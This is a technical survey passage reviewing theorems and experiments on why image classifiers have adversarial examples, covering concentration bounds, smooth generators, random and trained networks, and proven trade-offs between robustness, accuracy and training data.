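Another way to describe photographs is as the output of an image generator. Many generators turn a short list of random numbers, the latent vector, into a picture. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assume that the data come from such a generator. The latent vector has d independent standard normal coordinates, and the generator is smooth, meaning that moving the latent vector by a distance t changes the image by at most L·t, where L is the generator's Lipschitz constant.

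Any labelling of images is then also a labelling of latent vectors, and those follow a normal distribution whatever the images look like. Suppose no label covers more than half of the generated images. The inequality for half-spaces puts most latent vectors close to one with a different label, and the smoothness of the generator keeps the two images close as well. At least a share

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²))

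of images is within η of an image with another label. For η = 2L that is 83%. The classifier doesn't need to make any errors beforehand, because the theorem counts every change of label. The altered image is also one that the generator could have produced, so the attacker doesn't have to leave the data distribution.

This result does not depend on the number of pixels. A latent vector has a typical length of about √d. If we scale the images to the same typical length and L = 1, a change of 2L is 20% of an image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. If a generator with 100 latent numbers produced larger images and L stayed the same relative to their length, the theorem would be no stronger.

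The bound is stronger with more classes. If the classes are equally common, the mean distance from a latent vector to the nearest one with a different label is at most 0.80 for two classes, 0.47 for 10 and 0.28 for 1,000. With two classes, the mean distance equals this limit if a single flat boundary separates them in the latent space. Classifiers whose class regions are split into many scattered pieces are easier to attack.

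Fawzi and colleagues compared the limit with real networks, using a generator with d = 100. For CIFAR-10, the limit guarantees that for at least a quarter of images, a change of at most 10% of the image's length is enough to alter the label. The corresponding measured distance was 0.02% for a standard network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, so the theorem doesn't rule out a classifier 50 times as robust as the adversarially trained network. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the limit was 36% and the best network reached 1.4%. They suspect their estimate of the generator's smoothness is too cautious, because the limits and measurements were much closer in the latent space, within a factor of three on SVHN.

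Some of the networks' weakness comes from images that the generator would never produce. When the attacker had to stay within the generator's output, the distance needed to fool the adversarially trained network rose from 0.2% to 0.83%. A defender can recover much of this difference by replacing each input with the closest image the generator can produce and then classifying that image. Fawzi and colleagues proved that the resulting classifier is always at least half as robust to arbitrary changes as the original is to changes within the generator's output.

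They also proved that accurate classifiers share adversarial examples. If two classifiers disagree on a share q of images and no label is too common, the share of images for which a single change of size η alters both labels is at least the value of the formula above minus 2q. This helps explain why attacks carry over from one model to another.

The theorem applies to a person's labels as much as to a network's. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust to small changes, natural images can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional. So either the theorem's assumptions don't hold for photographs, or human vision has adversarial examples too. The theorem doesn't require an exact generator, but the limit on mean robustness rises by the average distance between generated and real images.

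### One condition for all of them

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, found a single condition that spheres, cubes, normal distributions and smooth generators all satisfy. It compares two ways to measure how far another distribution is from the distribution of a class. The transport distance is the root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The relative entropy measures the same difference in terms of information and ignores distance. The condition, a transport inequality, is that for every other distribution

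transport distance ≤ σ · √(2 · relative entropy),

where σ is a constant that Dohmatob compares to the natural noise level of the class.

The proof is short. Let B be the set of points that the classifier gets wrong, with a share r of the class, and let F be the set of points more than ε away from B, with a share s. Keeping only the part of a distribution that lies in a set of probability r gives a new distribution with a relative entropy of ln(1/r). By the transport inequality, the part in B is therefore within σ√(2 ln(1/r)) of the whole class, and the part in F is within σ√(2 ln(1/s)) of it. Moving probability from B to F takes a distance of at least ε, so

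ε ≤ σ · [√(2 ln(1/r)) + √(2 ln(1/s))].

Two sets that are far apart can't both hold much of the probability. So if the classifier errs on 1% of the class, at most 1% of the class is farther than 6.1σ from the nearest misclassified input.

The value of σ depends on the distribution:

| Distribution of the class | σ |
|---|---|
| Uniform on the unit sphere | 1/√(n − 1) |
| Uniform on the unit cube | 0.40 |
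| Normal | largest standard deviation in any direction |
| Smooth generator with normal latent vectors | L |

For the inner sphere of the concentric-spheres task at n = 500 and a 1% error rate, Dohmatob's formula limits the mean distance to 0.19, while the exact calculation gives 0.10. The formula is again somewhat less precise because it is more general.

The entry for the normal distribution shows that the strength of the guarantee depends on how many directions the class substantially varies in. Points in a normal class that varies equally in all n directions typically lie about σ√n from its centre, so when n is large, an attack of a few σ is small by comparison. If nearly all of the variation is along one line, σ is about as large as the whole spread of the class, even in a million dimensions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a small change will succeed.

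Dohmatob also states a version for ℓ∞ changes in which the distance shrinks by a further factor of √n. That version is wrong, because its proof reverses an inequality between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. A counterexample is a classifier that errs on a standard normal class only when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33. Its error rate is 1%, but a typical point needs an ℓ∞ change of about 2.33 to reach an error, for any n.

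### Forcing a chosen label

In all these theorems, the attacker accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because the region with the chosen label may be far smaller than half of the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to targeted attacks. They assume that every label covers at least a fixed fraction V₀ of the cube, independent of n.

The proof expands the target region twice, as in the theorem for Lévy families. An expansion by

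ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π)

is enough to cover half of the cube, and a further expansion by ε covers all but exp(−πε²) of it. With a probability of at least 1 − U·exp(−πε²), a random image therefore has a point within ε + ε₀ that gets the chosen label. Choosing the label costs at most an extra distance of ε₀, which is 0.86 if each label covers at least a tenth of the cube, 1.48 for a thousandth and 2.10 for a millionth.

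This extra distance doesn't shrink as n grows, but it becomes a small part of the total distance. Suppose an untargeted attack may change each coordinate by 8/255, which makes ε 1.74 for a 32-by-32 colour image and 12.2 for a 224-by-224 one. With ten labels of equal volume, guaranteeing a targeted attack takes 2.2 times the MSE of the untargeted one for the small image, but only 1.15 times for the large one.

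The assumption about V₀ is stronger than it looks. Accuracy depends only on the labels of real images, and if those fill a tiny part of the cube, a classifier can label them all correctly while giving one class almost no volume. This undercuts the argument by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues that an accurate classifier has to give every common class a fair share of the cube. Nearly all of the cube looks like static, and the training data doesn't determine how a network divides that part among the classes.

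The assumption also fails for systems with very many outputs. A model that writes 100 tokens from a list of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses, so some responses must occupy at most 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ of the input space. If the input were an image cube, ε₀ for such a response would be at least 19, which is about a third of the diameter for a 32-by-32 colour image and about 5% for a 224-by-224 one. For 1,000 tokens, ε₀ would be at least 60, which exceeds the diameter for the smaller image, so the theorem guarantees nothing for images of that size. Some responses may have no region at all, because no input leads to them.

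These figures limit what the theorem guarantees, but they don't show that such attacks need large perturbations. Even if the number of outputs grows with n, the relative size of the perturbation still vanishes as long as the logarithm of that number grows more slowly than n. An attacker who would accept any of many similar responses also has a larger target than one who needs exact wording.

### The assumptions compared

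In the table, U, L and σ are the constants defined above, r is the error rate before the attack, and s is the share of inputs that remain safe. The theorems for untargeted attacks on the sphere and the cube, and the simple form of the generator theorem, also require the label in question to cover at most half of the space.

| Theorem | Distribution | Distance | Must the classifier already err? | What exists |
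|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, sphere | density at most U times uniform | along the surface; also holds for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | no | another label within ε, or an error, for a share 1 − U·√(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) |
| Shafahi and colleagues, cube | density at most U times uniform | ℓ2; weak for ℓ∞ | no | another label within ε, or an error, for a share 1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε) |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | any normal Lévy family | the one that defines the family | yes | a real error within about 1/√n of the diameter, for nearly all inputs |
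| Fawzi and colleagues | smooth generator with normal latent vectors | any norm in which the generator is smooth | no | another label within 2L, for 83% of images |
| Dohmatob | each class obeys a transport inequality | along the data surface; ℓ2 in flat space | yes | a wrong label within σ[√(2 ln(1/r)) + √(2 ln(1/s))], for all but a share s |
| Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, targeted | density on the cube at most U; every label covers at least V₀ | ℓ2 | no | the chosen label within ε + ε₀, for a share 1 − U·exp(−πε²) |

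### Finding the points

These theorems all prove that an adversarial example exists within a certain distance, but they don't give its direction. In high dimensions, finding the direction is most of the difficulty, because a random step from a point in 3,072 dimensions typically has less than 2% of its length in any one chosen direction. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, list which published theorems come with an attack algorithm. The theorems of Shafahi and colleagues and of Fawzi and colleagues don't include one.

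Bastounis and colleagues describe an analysis of a linear classifier on data that isn't concentrated in very small volumes. Under these conditions, a gradient-based attack finds small adversarial changes efficiently, one change works on many inputs from the same class, and random changes usually fail. The analysis also extends to some curved boundaries.

When the input's coordinates are independent, efficient attacks exist against any classifier with a large enough error rate. Earlier proofs of concentration showed only that most points are close to a given set. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a nearby point in that set, with distance measured by the number of coordinates changed. The method comes from attacks on coin-tossing protocols, in which several parties exchange messages to produce a random bit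 and an attacker alters a few messages to bias it. In the attack on a classifier, the input's coordinates correspond to the messages, and an error corresponds to the attacker's desired result.

The algorithm can treat the classifier as a black box, since it only needs to draw new samples from the distribution and check whether a given point is in the target set. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) lowers the number of changed coordinates to the best possible and develops reductions that give such algorithms in other spaces. In these settings, a defender can't rely on nearby errors being too hard to find.

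Both requirements are harder to meet in practice. The algorithm must check whether a candidate is in the target set, and if that set is the error region, this means knowing the true label of a new input. The coordinates must also be independent, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated. In addition, the algorithm replaces a few coordinates completely, which could leave visible specks in an image, while the usual image attacks change every pixel slightly.

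## Proofs about the networks people actually train

The theorems that hold for every classifier rely on assumptions about how the data are distributed. Other proofs rely on properties of the network instead, so they can cover photographs without assuming anything about their distribution. They can also cover tasks that some other classifier would perform robustly.

### Many small changes that add up

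Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the simplest argument of this kind in 2014, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A linear classifier multiplies each of the n input coordinates by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, w·x, and chooses between two labels by the sign of the score. Suppose an attacker may change each coordinate by ε. The most damaging choice is to raise every coordinate with a positive weight and lower every coordinate with a negative one, or the reverse. All the terms of the sum then move in the same direction, and the score changes by

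ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

For weights of a given average size, this grows in proportion to n. If a coin toss decides whether each coordinate goes up or down, most of the terms cancel, and the typical change is only ε · √(w₁² + … + wₙ²), which grows as √n.

For example, suppose n is 3,072, every weight is plus or minus 1/√n, or 0.018, and the input's coordinates are about 1 in size. An input unrelated to the weights has a score of about plus or minus 1. Random changes of 0.03 per coordinate move the score by about 0.03, while the worst changes of the same size move it by 1.7, enough to reverse the label. If n is 150,528, with the weights still plus or minus 1/√n, random changes still move the score by about 0.03, but the worst ones move it by 11.6. If n is 100, even the worst changes move it by only 0.3.

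The worst change is √n times as effective as a random one when all the weights have the same magnitude, and about 0.8√n times as effective when they follow a normal distribution. If the classifier uses only one coordinate, the two are equally effective.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% of digits with a worst-case change of 0.25 per pixel, a quarter of the range from black to white. People can still read the changed digits easily.

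The argument is incomplete because it covers how far an attacker can move the score but not how large the score already is. Suppose one class is brighter than the other by 0.5 in each of n pixels. A classifier that adds up the pixels separates the two classes by 0.5n, while a change of 0.03 per pixel moves the score by at most 0.03n, so the change is harmless in any dimension. Extra dimensions help the attacker only if the scores of ordinary inputs grow more slowly than the sum of the absolute weights.

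Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers keep them close to linear, using components such as ReLUs, to make them easier to train. To test whether this near-linearity matters, they used an attack that treats the network as linear. It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate of a nonlinear MNIST network to 89.4%. Training on such examples reduced the rate to 17.9%, while training on digits with random changes of the same size reduced it only to 86.2%.

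### Why random noise misses the boundary

As Ford and colleagues found with noisy images, random changes have to be much larger than changes chosen by an attacker to fool a classifier. If an image with n dimensions is at a distance r from a flat boundary, it has to move about r√n in a random direction to cross it. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends this to an attacker who can combine m random directions freely but use no others. The distance is about r√(n/m), so an attacker who controls only 1% of the directions needs a change ten times as large as one who controls them all.

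They proved that the same holds for curved boundaries if the boundary bends little over the distances involved. The permitted curvature is proportional to m/n, so the condition is strictest for purely random noise. They then tested the formula on four trained networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With m between 1% and 100% of n, the measured distances were on average at most 10% larger than predicted. In one demonstration, they allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes, which gave about one direction for every 228 dimensions. An invisible mixture of these words still changed the network's label for a photograph.

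The formula relates the two distances but does not show that r is small. For a fixed r, more dimensions make a classifier more robust to random noise, which Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard call a blessing of dimensionality.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, considered noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius R around the image. They proved that such noise crosses a flat boundary at distance r with a probability of at most

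½ · (1 − r²/R²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image and noise up to ten times r, this is about one in ten million.

They also trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In the median pair, the network labelled 95.8% of test images correctly, and a gradient-based attack could fool it on 90%. They then tried 2,000 random changes to each vulnerable image. Random changes up to five times as large as the successful attack fooled the network on 2.6% of these images, and changes up to ten times as large fooled it on 40.6%. On two ImageNet networks, where n is 49 times as large, random changes up to ten times as large as the attack fooled the networks on only 2.5% and 1.4% of the vulnerable images.

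These results show the expected pattern, but the formula greatly underestimates how often noise causes errors. For the CIFAR-10 networks, 2,000 changes of up to ten times r should succeed on at most 0.02% of images, but they succeeded on 40.6%. Either the boundaries aren't flat on that scale, or the attack often missed the closest error. If the closest error were at 63% of the distance the attack found, a flat boundary would give roughly the measured rate. Sutton and colleagues also tried adding large random noise during training, which lowered accuracy a lot and did little against attacks.

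### Gradients at the start of training

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) extended the linear argument to deep networks. A small ℓ∞ change of size ε can raise the loss by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient (the sum of the absolute values of its n coordinates). Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues proved that this norm grows as √n in a newly initialised network, almost regardless of the architecture.

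Standard initialisation for ReLU networks draws each weight at random with mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit. This keeps signals at about the same strength from layer to layer. In a fully connected network with hidden layers of h₁ and h₂ units, the effect of one pixel on the output is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output.

1. There are h₁·h₂ paths. The ReLUs switch off about half of the units in each layer, which leaves about h₁·h₂/4.
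2. A path's contribution is the product of its three weights, which has a variance of (2/n)·(2/h₁)·(2/h₂) = 8/(n·h₁·h₂).
3. The contributions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to 2/n.

The widths cancel, and depth has no effect either, because adding a layer of h units multiplies the number of active paths by h/2 and the variance of each by 2/h. Each coordinate of the gradient is therefore about 1/√n in size, and the absolute values of the n coordinates sum to about √n. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted growth in proportion to n because they held the average weight fixed, whereas standard initialisation makes the weights smaller as n grows.

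The result also covers convolutional networks, apart from small effects at the edges of the image. Average pooling, which replaces neighbouring values with their mean, reduces the gradients. The proof doesn't cover residual connections, which let signals bypass a layer. Starting with much smaller weights wouldn't solve the problem, because a deep network couldn't learn with so little signal getting through.

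The proof also requires independent random weights, and training makes weights dependent on one another. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels and trained a similar convolutional network for each size. After ordinary training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew as √n and vulnerability grew with it, although accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. Adversarial training weakened this dependence on image size and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. During training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and the gap between them increased as √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from their training points, networks may return to the gradients they had at initialisation.

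### Random networks

A large gradient doesn't prove that a small change to the input will flip the label, because the gradient could shrink after the first tiny step. Several theorems rule out such shrinking for networks with random weights.

The linear case again shows why. Suppose the weight vector has length 1 and a random direction. Then the score of an input x is only about ‖x‖/√n, just as a random point on a sphere is close to the equator. Moving the input about that far along the weight vector is enough to reverse the score's sign. A deep random network has the same weakness if its gradient stays nearly constant over that distance, which is the hard part to prove.

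*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) considers fully connected ReLU networks of constant depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. It proves that for any fixed input x of dimension n and most choices of weights, following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√n, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) shows that one step is enough for two-layer networks. If the activation function is smooth, the proof holds for any width less than exponential in n.

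*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the single-step result to networks of any constant depth, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the width condition.

The limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues proved that some random ReLU networks whose depth grows as a power of n compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples but is useless as a classifier. In their bound, the constant in front of 1/√n grows exponentially with the number of layers.

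Theorems for convolutional networks came later. Daniely's 2025 paper *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* applies an isoperimetric inequality to the randomness of the weights instead of the data. If the first layer's weights have no preferred direction, a random network with a fixed input behaves like a fixed network with a randomly rotated input. The space of rotated inputs concentrates, so most of them are close to one for which the network's output has the opposite sign. If all the activation functions are odd, meaning σ(−z) = −σ(z), only the first layer has to be random. The later layers can have any depth, width and weights, as long as the weights don't depend on the first layer's.

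Daniely's proof doesn't provide an attack. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that a single gradient step finds an adversarial example with a probability of at least 95%, at a distance of order ‖x‖/√n for typical inputs. No theorem of this kind can guarantee a distance of smaller order, because a random linear classifier already requires a perturbation of that order. The proof assumes constant depth, a smooth activation function (which excludes ReLU), and a limit on how fast the layers widen.

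Neither convolutional theorem fits ordinary photographs well. Both need many channels at each position in the input grid, whereas a colour photograph has three. With four channels, the distance in Daniely's theorem for odd activations exceeds the length of the image. The theorem is more informative for a first layer that cuts a 224-by-224 image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 768 numbers at each of 196 positions. The theorem then guarantees a change that succeeds with 90% probability within a distance of between 2.5% and 35% of the image's length. The upper end applies when the patches resemble one another, as they often do in photographs.

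### What training leaves random

Training changes the weights, so these theorems don't directly cover trained networks. But Melamed and colleagues studied one case in which part of the network provably stays random, when a two-layer network is trained on data in a linear subspace (a flat region with fewer dimensions than the input). Daniely lists their work and that of Vardi and colleagues as proofs that trained two-layer networks have adversarial examples.

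Plain gradient descent changes the weight vector of a first-layer unit only by adding multiples of training inputs. If all the inputs lie in a subspace of dimension k, the part of the weight vector perpendicular to that subspace keeps its random initial value. This part has no effect on the output for inputs in the subspace, but it can change the output when an attacker moves an input out of the subspace.

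With standard initialisation, the squared length of the gradient in these perpendicular directions is proportional to (n − k)/n. If k is much smaller than n, perpendicular changes affect the network's output about as strongly as if its first layer had never been trained. For CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 by 256 by copying pixels, k is at most 3,072 and n is 196,608, so more than 98% of the directions are perpendicular to all the data. Training can still raise the network's scores on the data, and fooling a more confident network takes a larger change.

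A defender can shrink the leftover weights by starting with smaller ones or by using weight decay, which reduces every weight slightly at each step. Projecting each input onto the subspace before classifying it removes their effect. None of these methods protects against changes within the subspace. Real photographs don't lie exactly in a linear subspace. They vary a little in most directions, so training adjusts the corresponding weights slowly instead of leaving them untouched.

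### From random networks to trained ones

A random network gives most inputs a score near zero because its weights are unrelated to them. Training raises the scores of the data, which could move the errors much farther away. Daniely and Shacham checked this on MNIST by training networks with two to eight layers to separate even digits from odd ones. They scaled every image to a length of 28, so the theory for random networks predicts errors at a distance of about 1. For most of the 1,000 images they tested, gradient descent found an error within a few units, so training had made the networks only a little more robust than the theory predicts.

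Another difference could be that trained networks are less linear. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear during training. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on ReLU networks, which are exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions. The line from an image towards its adversarial version crossed many of these regions, and tended to cross more than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation.

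That conclusion is too strong. Near-linearity, as Bartlett and colleagues define it, requires only that the gradient change little overall, so a network can be nearly linear along a line that crosses many regions if each crossing changes the gradient only slightly. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found evidence of near-linearity for very small input changes. When they attacked CIFAR-10 networks with changes of 0.5% of the pixel range, the average size of a network's gradient predicted its vulnerability almost exactly.

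At larger distances, the boundary is more complicated. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, 2026) measured it around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They searched for the smallest adversarial change, then for the smallest one perpendicular to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next.

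Flat boundaries can't explain this, because an image in one of ten classes has at most nine boundaries with other classes. If all of them were flat, each would have one direction perpendicular to it, and any direction at right angles to all of those would run parallel to every boundary. The boundary of a trained network must therefore bend around the image, unlike the boundary of a nearly linear score.

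Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training pushed the boundary away from the images and made it flatter. The training method mattered much more than the architecture or the accuracy. The more robust networks had the flatter boundaries, which is evidence against the original claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable mainly because they are too linear. A linear score is robust if its gradient is small compared with the score itself. At random initialisation, a network's gradient is too large relative to its score, and ordinary training doesn't improve the ratio enough.

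### Robust networks that training misses

A network can still be too small to be robust. A theorem by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, as summarised by Bastounis and colleagues, says that for any fixed depth and layer sizes, there is a data distribution with well-separated classes on which every accurate network of that design is vulnerable. A deeper or wider network can be both accurate and stable on the same data, but training can't produce one while the design stays fixed. The proof tailors the distribution to the design, so it doesn't show that photographs cause the same problem.

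Another theorem in their survey concerns data on which networks of the same design can be perfectly accurate whether they are robust or vulnerable. The weights of a robust network and a vulnerable one can be arbitrarily close together. Since both are perfectly accurate, accuracy provides no basis for selecting the robust one during training.

For the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, a network could average each block of copied pixels and then apply a classifier for 32-by-32 images. Averaging can't increase the largest change to any pixel, so this network would be exactly as robust to ℓ∞ changes at 256 by 256 pixels as the smaller classifier is at 32 by 32. Ordinarily trained networks, however, became more vulnerable as the images grew. A trained network can therefore be vulnerable even when a more robust classifier exists for the same data, so its failures don't show that robustness is impossible.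 Daniely and Shacham consider such cases the most interesting, because people recognise the images without being fooled.

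## Proofs that robustness costs accuracy, data or model size

Since 2018, researchers have proved that on some tasks, even where a robust classifier exists, robustness lowers the best possible accuracy or requires more training examples or a larger network. Others have proved limits on how much robustness one popular defence can guarantee. The input dimension n appears in most of these results, but in several it matters less than it first seems to.

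### Accuracy: one strong feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and n weak features. Each weak feature is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is of order 1/√n.

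Suppose n = 3,072 and η = 3/√n, or 0.054. The sign of a single weak feature then matches the label only 52% of the time. But the average of all n weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√n, so its sign matches the label with probability Φ(3), or 99.9%. If p is 0.95, a classifier that uses only this average is more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η can subtract 2ηy from each weak feature. This moves the feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, so the weak features have the same distribution as those of the other class. The accuracy of the averaging classifier falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. The change per feature is 0.108 for n = 3,072 and 0.015 for n = 150,528, but the ℓ2 norm of the whole change is 6 in both cases.

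Every other way of combining the features has the same problem. Let a be a classifier's error rate on inputs whose strong feature is right, and b its error rate on inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Its overall error rate is δ = pa + (1 − p)b.

1. In a share p of inputs, the strong feature is right. After the attack it still indicates y, but the weak features indicate −y. An unaltered input of class −y with a wrong strong feature looks exactly the same, and the classifier mislabels those as y at rate b. It therefore gives the attacked inputs their original label, y, at rate b.
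2. In the other inputs, every feature indicates −y after the attack, and the classifier answers y only at rate a.
3. Robust accuracy is therefore at most pb + (1 − p)a.
4. Since p is at least ½, this is at most p/(1 − p) times pa + (1 − p)b, which is δp/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ. A classifier with 99% accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% accuracy the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it. More training data can't raise these limits, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

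The theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition, so the right answer stays y whatever the attacker does. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attack doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. The objection is reasonable because, with the numbers above, a typical altered input is over three million times as likely to come from class −y as from class y, so a classifier that changes its answer is making the best guess from the altered input. The theorem describes a real trade-off only if the original label is still the one that matters. That would be true of photographs if they contained weak features that predict the label but that people can't see.

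### Features that people can't see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues found evidence of such features. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the true label, and non-robust if an attacker can remove or reverse that correlation within the budget.

They took the CIFAR-10 training images, picked a new class for each one at random, and changed the image slightly until a standard network gave it the new class. They then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks full of mistakes, with dogs labelled "ship" and frogs labelled "truck". A new network trained only on this set still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

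Visible features may account for a small part of this result, since the changes could have added faint traces of the new class. They cannot explain the result of a stricter version, in which every image of a given class received the same wrong label. Visible features then pointed consistently to the wrong answer, yet the new network still reached 43.7% accuracy. The attacks must therefore have added patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs and predict their labels. If separately trained networks learn the same patterns, this also helps explain why adversarial examples carry over from one network to another.

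In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good robust accuracy, so vulnerability to adversarial examples depends partly on the training data.

These experiments show that networks can use non-robust features, but not that they need them. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a task for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, yet ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile one.

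### Whether the classes are far enough apart

In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the classes overlap because noise can produce the same input under either label. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that image classes don't overlap. For each training image, they found the closest image with a different label, measured in ℓ∞ distance.

| Images | Usual ℓ∞ budget | Smallest distance between classes |
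|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

(For the last two sets, the figures leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.)

If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest class is robust to any perturbation smaller than r. An image that moves by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so its label can't change. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy isn't intrinsic to image classification.

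The theorem requires the classes themselves to be separated, while the measurements cover only a finite sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but the difference is larger than they suggest, because in high dimensions almost any noisy sample looks separated. Among 50,000 points drawn from the task of Tsipras and colleagues with n = 3,072, the closest pair would almost certainly be more than 3 apart in ℓ∞ distance, about 14 times the separation the theorem requires for an attacker with a budget of 2η. The sample would pass the separation test more easily than CIFAR-10 does, although no classifier for that task is both accurate and robust.

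Human vision is better evidence that accurate, robust classifiers exist, since people label photographs correctly and small changes to the photographs rarely affect their answers. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) accepts this argument but proves that such a classifier may be impossible to learn from examples. In the construction, some coordinates have signs that an attacker cannot change, and an arbitrary rule determines the label from the pattern of these signs. The sign of one more coordinate gives the label directly, but an attacker can change it.

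A classifier that rounds its input and applies the rule has 100% robust accuracy, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. A learner can reach 100% ordinary accuracy by reading the last coordinate. But it can infer the rule only for the patterns in its examples, so on average over the possible tasks, every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51%. A robust classifier also exists in the learning problems where efficient algorithms can't find one, but here even unlimited computation wouldn't help.

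The networks that Yang and colleagues trained failed in a similar way. They had learned to be robust mainly on their training images. An adversarially trained network classified 93% of attacked CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but only 44% of attacked test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed this gap and raised the robust accuracy of their best CIFAR-10 network from 48.6% to 52.3%. A larger training set might also have helped.

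### Data: a task that one example teaches

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust learning can take many more examples than ordinary learning. In their main task, the two classes follow normal distributions centred on θ and −θ. The unknown vector θ has n coordinates and length √n, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ proportional to n^(1/4), which is much larger than 1 when n is large.

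One example is enough to train an accurate classifier. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are mostly noise, but on a new input the noise terms nearly cancel, while the n contributions from θ add up.

An attacker can make the noise in the weights add up too, by moving each coordinate against the sign of its weight. Averaging N examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√N. When this noise dominates the weights, changing each coordinate by ε lowers the score by about 0.8·ε·n·σ/√N. The typical score is about n, so keeping it positive requires N of order ε²σ², which is of order ε²√n.

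For example, with n = 3,072 and σ = 3.7, a single example gives about 99.99% accuracy, but only about 2% robust accuracy against changes of 0.5 per coordinate, half the typical size of a coordinate of θ. Averaging ten examples raises robust accuracy above 99.9%. For n = 150,528, with σ increased in proportion to n^(1/4), the same method needs about 30 examples to exceed 99.9% robust accuracy.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√n/log n examples, the expected robust error is close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer. The proof uses a single fixed change for each class, so the result holds even if the attacker doesn't adapt to the classifier.

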